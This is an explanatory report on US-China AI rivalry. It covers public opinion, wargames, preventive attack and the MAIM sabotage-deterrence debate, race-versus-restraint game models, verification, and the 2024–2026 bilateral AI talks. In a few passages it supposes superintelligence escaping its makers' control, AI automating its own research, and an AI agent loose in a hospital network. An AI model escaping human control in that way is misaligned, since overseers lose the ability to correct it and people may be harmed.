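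The public's beliefs about who is ahead in AI are not very firm either. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called the two equal and 33% were unsure, according to Seth and Quaggin of the *South China Morning Post*. Yet a poll by the British firm Public First, reported by Futurism, found that 51% of Americans thought their own country led and only 24% chose China. The questions differed, and some people who would otherwise name a country may choose "equal" if it is offered, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order. In 11 of the 15 countries that Public First surveyed, people put China ahead.

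Research with Chinese participants has mostly measured views of AI rather than of the United States. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared public preferences for AI regulation and found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. These preferences are a little discouraging for an agreement, although someone can want national rules in general and still accept a specific deal with a rival. Neither study can show what Chinese officials would do if they thought they were falling behind.

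### Teams that play governments

Simulation games let players do far more than choose Safe or Unsafe. In Intelligence Rising, teams typically play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and compete or cooperate over several years of imagined AI progress. Its developers began designing it at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. In 2024 they published what facilitators had observed in 43 games.

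In the game, races usually developed between the companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the developers' finding that companies stressed safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". A government that believed its own companies would have misjudged the risk at home, and a foreign government had even less information. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force. The developers also reported that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

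These observations come from facilitators who know the game well but who helped create the situations they described. They did not run matched games in which some teams could see their rival's progress and others could not. Mistrust may have caused the races, or the players may have arrived expecting a race because the game was about one.

RAND's games more closely resemble the problem of judging a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players advised the US president. The players received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

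The players had to decide whether either claim was technically believable, and many wanted the government to get better at judging such claims. But their advice depended heavily on their existing views about AGI. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it could destabilise relations with China. Those more worried about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players could therefore read the same report about China and recommend opposite policies. Better intelligence on China's programme would not have settled this disagreement, which was partly about what AGI would do for whoever had it.

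Predd and colleagues do not say how many players took each view, and players who worry about AI's dangers may differ from the others in other ways too. RAND could test the effect of beliefs about China more directly by telling half the teams that China was eight months behind and the other half that it was level, then comparing their advice. It runs enough games to do this. It had run 52 in nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, and has now run hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

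### Volunteers and cabinets

The people in these studies had little at stake. Someone who chose Unsafe in the online race risked losing a few pounds, and a player who recommends a confrontation with China in one of RAND's two-hour sessions doesn't face the consequences of one. Leaders have months to decide, advisers who disagree with one another, and secret intelligence of uneven quality. They might be more careful than volunteers because a mistake could kill people, or take more risks because they could lose power if they fall behind a rival.

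Games also give players information that governments have to guess at. The online race displayed each player's exact position and the exact chance of a setback. RAND's scenario stated that Chinese leaders had decided to pursue AGI, whereas analysts still disagree about whether a phrase in China's Five-Year Plan means AGI. Reports of such a decision would be far stronger evidence of Beijing's plans than anything public.

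Sometimes the moderator of a game also decides how the rival reacts. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The American players could not learn from this how Beijing would actually respond, because it was the moderator's judgement, though it may be a reasonable one.

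Experienced officials face the same difficulty in planning exercises. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, assembled American agencies in 2022 to plan for an AI arms race with China, with possible outcomes ranging from trade wars to military ones and even AGI. The participants knew how their own government worked but still had to imagine China's decisions.

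## Fear of a decisive lead, deterrence and preventive attack

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may risk a dangerous fight now if it thinks its position will be hopeless later. It may launch a *preventive attack*, using force or sabotage to weaken the rival before it becomes stronger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks China's leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

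A leader who fears a rival's decisive lead compares war with what they expect to happen if peace continues, and that expectation may be wrong. If Beijing mistakenly believed that an American company was weeks away from superintelligence, it could see an attack on the company's data centres as self-defence.

The case for attacking needs four beliefs:

1. AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
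2. The rival is close to getting it.
3. The rival would use it.
4. Sabotage or force would stop the rival.

The leader in the earlier example rates domination as a harm of 100 and war as a harm of 30. An attack prevents domination only if all four beliefs are true, so it is worth launching only if the probability that all four are true is above 30%. The estimates below are invented, and each is conditional on the beliefs above it being true. Their product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22%, so the leader waits.

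| Belief | Estimate | Combined probability if the leader becomes certain of it |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage is possible | 80% | 28% |
| The rival is close | 50% | 45% |
| The rival would use it | 80% | 28% |
| An attack would work | 70% | 32% |

This leader will attack once certain that the rival is close, or that an attack would work. Suppose a spy's report makes the leader certain that the rival is close, when the true chance is only 10%. The leader then attacks based on an estimate of 45%, when the correct figure is about 4%.

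A leader needs less conviction to order sabotage than open war because sabotage would do less harm. If a cyberattack were a harm of only 10, the leader would order it even with a 40% chance of success, since the combined probability of the four beliefs would be 13%. But a leader who is sure that any one of the four beliefs is false has no reason to attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that this temptation could keep the peace. They expected states to sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, and reasoned that no state would try if every state knew this. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

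Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a project it fears. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. States would begin with minor sabotage and escalate if the rival carried on.

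For this to work, each side has to observe certain things and hold the right beliefs about what the other side has observed. In the table, the United States is in the lead, but the roles could be reversed.

| | What China must be able to tell | What the United States must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the line | Whether American AIs are designing their successors by themselves | That China would notice, and would object |
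| Sabotage | Whether its attacks would do enough damage | That China could do the damage and would accept the risk |
| Stopping | Whether the Americans have really stopped | That China would see this and leave them alone |

Deterrence depends mostly on what American officials believe about China's abilities. Suppose China could detect and stop 80% of attempts at a secret recursion. If American officials know this, they expect to succeed only 20% of the time and may decide not to try. If they wrongly think China would stop only 30%, they expect to succeed 70% of the time, so they go ahead and China probably attacks. Overestimating China's abilities could keep the peace for a while, because the United States might hold back for fear of attacks that China couldn't carry out.

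China could correct an American underestimate of its abilities by demonstrating them. But if China showed that it had a way into an American company's network, the company could close off that access.

### Seeing the line

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear, unmistakable threshold, whereas AI research has no such threshold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes the same objection in more detail. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can keep moving towards full automation without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend this. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A foreign observer would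 have to distinguish this from a recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. But a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid is obvious, even if nobody knows in advance what the response will be. With AI, a government may be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it.

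The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a government would have to react. MIRI thinks a recursion could plausibly go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

Hidden progress is a related problem. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge in their proposal. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. He and his coauthors had suggested that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

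Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects has more reason to act on poor evidence than one that hasn't. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) shared this concern in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's response to the proposal. They expected each side to study the other with almost paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

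### Whether sabotage would work

Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so if a saboteur damages the model, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. Destroying hardware is harder. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and companies, so engineers could switch off the power before an attack reached most of the chips. The essay also describes simulation games its author watched, in which teams' sabotage slowed each other's AI projects but did not stop them.

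Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that either country would need nuclear-armed missiles to hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easier to disrupt than this suggests, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

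RAND's experts also objected that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without ending a project. It forces the targeted country to spend money on protection, and a country that ignores repeated warnings reveals how determined it is.

How much a delay would help the attacker depends on the size of the rival's lead. If Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, a six-month interruption to American development would remove most of the lead, provided Chinese developers kept their usual pace. That might be enough to prevent a decisive American advantage. But Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so an attack that stopped American progress would slow China too.

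Experts disagree about how far governments should go to protect their AI projects from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that looks like a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage can't deter a country that is immune to it. RAND's experts favor more protection. Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack, whichever country is ahead.

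A Chinese official who expects the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else would see an American data centre being built under a mountain as a reason to attack before it is finished. If the official instead expects AI to spread gradually, the same data centre would look like an expensive way to protect property. Each recommendation therefore makes sense only under a particular assumption about what China believes.

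### Would China expect to lose everything?

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, asks in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence. He uses the phrase to mean that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power.

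He gives several reasons. AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into an enormous one. China watches American developers closely, and their security is probably too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. Superintelligence that escaped American control could harm China as much as the United States, so Beijing might fear an American project even if it trusted American intentions.

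There are also reasons to doubt that China would react to an American lead. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could know exactly what an American company was doing and still not see it as a threat. Spies who stole a training plan would still not learn how the finished system would affect the balance of power. China may also notice too late if progress is very fast, or keep up and have nothing to fear if it is slow. Delaney, however, thinks that months or years of acceleration would probably give China time to notice.

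China would also have to believe that the United States would use its advantage. Delaney cites the American record of pursuing regime change as a reason for Beijing to think so. But he notes that even if the United States were certain to win, it might still prefer trade to a conflict in which a few surviving Chinese warheads could reach its cities.

Delaney then estimates three probabilities:

- 70% that China would expect disempowerment
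- 60% that it would then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months
- 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that deterrence of this kind takes hold. The same numbers also imply a 42% chance that China carries out damaging attacks (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States does not back down (0.42 × 0.4). These are one researcher's guesses, and he says that they affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

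### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts the first of the four beliefs. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI will not let one nuclear power conquer another, because the weaker country could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

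To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead almost at once, or stop every weapon that survived. That would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The defender has many simpler countermeasures, most of which would not require advanced AI. It could build decoys, move missile submarines into large lakes or even hide bombs in the attacker's country.

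If Fearon is right, Chinese leaders have much less reason to fear an American lead, and the case for a preventive attack fails. His argument is strong against the idea that a few months' lead in AI would let the United States disarm China. He admits that he has no answer to AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among that country's main problems. He also says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own goals. A nuclear arsenal would do little to deter such AI, so fear of losing control of it could still give China a reason to stop an American project.

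Fearon also doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a danger isn't unlikely just because it is hard to imagine. They add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

A state's nuclear weapons also deter attacks on its data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something as apparently harmless as computing. Yet they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's best AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The most dangerous leader would therefore be one who thinks their country's nuclear deterrent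 works now but will soon fail.

### Power that resists counting

Satellite photographs ended the argument over Soviet missiles because both sides agreed on what a missile could do. Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a country has to within a factor of about three, but they have no agreed way to infer military power from chip counts and test scores. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so two governments with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger.

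Conflicting beliefs about who would win can cause a war even if neither side fears a decisive advantage. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units to each, and a war would do 10 units of damage to each. If both think the chances of winning are even, each expects 40 from a war (50 minus 10) and should accept any peaceful share above 40, such as an even split. But if each believes that its AI gives it a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war. No division of 100 gives both of them 55, so at least one will prefer to fight.

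A state may also be weaker than it knows because its rival has secretly broken into its military networks. Rendall and colleagues worry that such a state would enter a confrontation with too much confidence. But Fearon suggests that commanders who know their systems might be compromised will trust them less, which could make war slightly less likely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders hear about those doubts before a crisis.

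Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, concludes that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster race could be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but developers have since begun to withhold some of their best models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself leads companies to neglect safety and makes crises between states more likely.

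### Who holds these beliefs?

No government has publicly said that it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage through AI soon and would attack to prevent it. Mazarr thinks that neither Washington nor Beijing sees the competition this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports on their views, Chinese experts expect gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues also judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

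Public statements contain at most parts of the argument. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests he believes the prize is large, but not that he thinks China is about to claim it. Chinese officials have described models like Mythos as a danger to their country's infrastructure, which is a fear of hacking rather than conquest. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts know the case for stopping a rival's superintelligence project, and assume that Chinese analysts do too. But analysts may know the argument without accepting it, and they don't order attacks. Secret assessments could also differ entirely from these public statements.

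China may also have good reasons not to attack. Mueller points out that its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if China could then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

These beliefs could change quickly, and people who warn about AI may help to change them. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, examines what would push states towards war over AGI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper's answer to whether this could happen as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark added that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become helps them to prepare, but could also persuade them that a rival's project is worth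 attacking. Predd and colleagues report that, in RAND's exercises, players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's normal procedures.

Delaney notes that someone who wants mutual sabotage to restrain the race should make China more aware of the risks of superintelligence. Mueller, by contrast, thinks a country that is ahead should avoid exaggerating what AGI would do for its military while its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the US government could manage this, because AI companies have more influence over what people expect from AGI and can attract investors by promising a great deal.

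## Beliefs and the chances of an agreement

A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead can try to prevent it by agreement instead of by force. Before it signs a pact to slow AI development, it has to believe that the rival prefers mutual restraint to a race, that the rival believes the same about it, and that it would catch cheating in time to respond.

In September 2026 the first two beliefs seemed rare. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media treated American warnings as a way to help the United States. The two governments still agreed later that month to hold talks on AI's risks.

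### Does restraint pay?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that every government knows this and puts its own survival first. They argue that racing is a mistake on those assumptions, for three reasons. Rivals would have reason to attack the project. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end their own country's democracy.

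They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two numbers, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the assurance game at the start, the threshold was two-thirds.

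The threshold is low partly because holding back alone is only 1 point worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 58%. A state that expects the winner to dominate everyone might well value it that low. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad, since it may end in war or in an AI that nobody controls.

Another of their examples shows how a belief about China could justify racing. In it, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers these outcomes equally disastrous, it builds the superintelligence. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered Washington's estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

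In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave open whether the danger is greater than the prize. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other country *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk of misuse, war or loss of control. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

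Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a *coordination game*, which here means an assurance game. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. The payoffs then imply that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16/*c*.

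| Cost of acceleration (*c*) | Type of game | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 20 | Coordination game | 80% |
| 40 | Coordination game | 40% |
| 160 | Coordination game | 10% |

Katzke and Futerman are in effect claiming that the real *c* belongs near the bottom of this table. The RAND model can't settle that.

The model assumes that both countries have the same information and agree on the risks and rewards, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is important because a government can misjudge what its rival believes. Suppose both governments put the cost at 40, but American officials think that Chinese leaders put it at 10. The Americans expect China to accelerate, so they accelerate too, and China responds in kind. Both governments then act as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, even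 though their actual views of the cost don't create one.

Officials who think AGI is close will also find restraint harder to justify. In a version of the model with many rounds, mutual restraint can survive even when *c* is only 10, provided that cautious development has a higher payoff than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI arrives. The payoff has to be only 0.67 higher per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 6 higher if the chance is 50%.

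*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a pause on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. The states know how far apart they are and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but not whether superintelligence is possible. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race and gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The "clear leader" has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

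| What the states do | Evenly matched states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4–3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6–8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Over a wide range of costs, evenly matched states need to trust each other in order to pause. A clear leader will often pause without trust, but the laggard may then try to overtake it. More doubt about the technology helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling the model's measure of that doubt lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

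Pausing looks attractive in the model because a state that pauses removes all the risk and can still win. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to a careful race than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and a series of official measures that began in 2023, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Most of their evidence comes from Western countries, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. They leave for future work the case in which states disagree about the cost.

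### What inspectors would have to see

Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose a government needs to be 80% sure that its rival is complying, as in the second row of the RAND example, but starts at 60%. If inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report raises its confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. If they would catch a cheat only half the time, a clean report raises its confidence to 75%, which is still below 80%, so it races.

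Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite images with whistleblower reports, outside audits and controls built into the chips. States that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would need such evidence to answer at least three questions.

| Question | Possible evidence | What else the evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips does the country have? | Sales records, declared stocks, inspections | Smuggling routes and military stocks |
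| Where are the chips? | Satellite images, electricity use | Targets for sabotage |
| Are they training a powerful new model? | Records from the chips, auditors, whistleblowers | Model designs and intelligence work |

Even the number of chips could cause a dispute. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, or about 16 data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger. If China declared the smuggled chips, American investigators could use the list to find the smugglers, but leaving them out would give China a large hidden reserve and Washington good reason to call the declaration false.

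Katzke and Futerman draw on what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the *transparency-security tradeoff*. Inspections must reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that they help its army. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not widely used in a country's other activities.

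Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think a superintelligence project would pass them because it would need the very largest data centres, which a country could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI. The weak point in their argument is that companies move towards more powerful AI by training successive commercial models in data centres that also serve customers. Inspectors could see that a company was training something large without being able to tell whether it was an office assistant or a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

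China would need faster warning of a secret training run than the United States would. If American models lead by about eight months, Washington could discover a secret Chinese run several months late and still be ahead. Beijing has no such margin, so it would need to monitor American companies more closely than Washington needs to monitor Chinese ones. American officials who don't consider how their lead looks from Beijing might wrongly suspect that China wanted the extra monitoring in order to spy.

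### Trading knowledge for restraint

Inspection gives a laggard no reason to accept staying behind. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes that the leader share knowledge with laggards in exchange for restraint. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and gained help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of this help and inspects the countries that receive it.

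In the AI version, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes. Under the deal, the leader is sure to reach the most powerful AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

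Paying a laggard to stop research would often work less well than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that took the payments and stopped research would fall further behind each year, until it could no longer threaten to race and the leader could safely stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race.

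Whether a deal is possible can depend on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where the stakes are high, a deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything. A mistaken estimate could therefore prevent a deal that both sides would want. For example, if the laggard is two discoveries behind but the leader thinks it is three behind, the leader will refuse.

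Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side can't monitor the other at all. The deal still holds under some conditions, because cheating isn't always worthwhile. A laggard that did research in secret would have to fund it and might cause an accident that exposed the programme.

The nuclear record partly supports this. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear technology before they accepted the treaty. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But Stafford and Trager also cite studies that found countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help.

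China seems very unlikely to accept such a bargain if its leaders expect the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else. They would be agreeing to lose, with only American assurances about what happened next. The offer is much more attractive if they mainly want AI for factories and hospitals. Current American policy conflicts with such an offer, since Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

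### A common yardstick

Two governments that wanted to limit AI would also have to agree on how to measure it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested *perplexity*, a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

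Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If it always gives the correct word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct words.

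A single number that any laboratory can calculate would be useful in an agreement. Americans could measure an open-weight Chinese model themselves, but the best American models are closed, so China would have to trust an American company's figures or send someone to check them.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more powerful.

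Those objections would matter even more between rival states. If a model can pass the test and still become more dangerous, each government will suspect the other of arranging that. Scores on hard tasks are closer to what governments worry about, but the same Chinese model can look 3 or 35 points behind depending on which tasks are chosen.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, the talks produced no concrete decisions or joint statement. SecurityWeek reports that the White House called the talks "candid and constructive". The Chinese account on gov.cn called them "in-depth, professional and constructive" and promoted the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI.

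The make-up of the delegations was more informative than the adjectives used to describe the talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries. Americans could infer that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, and Chinese officials could infer that Washington saw AI as a security problem. The Americans also objected to misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the make-up of the delegations for the lack of progress, and want senior officials to bring real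 technical experts next time.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise probably didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted, so neither learned much about the other from it.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that agreeing on them was "a little hard" when the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would discuss how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He also described the Chinese as "substantially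 behind us".

Trump also made a rare public claim about what a rival leader believed. He said the Chinese had thought they had a "gigantic lead" in AI and that Xi was "very surprised at how well we have done". If that is accurate, Xi had badly misjudged the gap and corrected his view during Trump's visit. But Chinese military writers had for years described their country as behind, and Chinese security experts had spent April worrying about Mythos Preview. Xi may have been polite, in which case Trump left Beijing with a false belief about what Xi thought.

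The written accounts of the summit also differed. Liu (2026) compares them in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

### One agreement, two texts

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next talks as the two governments' first on AI under Trump. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This was a change from Geneva, and with the Treasury secretary in charge and tariffs on the same agenda, either side could reasonably suspect the other of treating AI safety as something to bargain with.

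Each government published its own version of the result at the end of the visit. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of the eight.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
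| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" is enough to explain the difference, so officials on either side would be wrong to read a hidden meaning into it. The difference could still cause trouble in a crisis. A Chinese duty officer who took "super intelligence" in its older sense, as AI far beyond human ability, might think the term didn't cover an ordinary AI agent loose in a hospital network.

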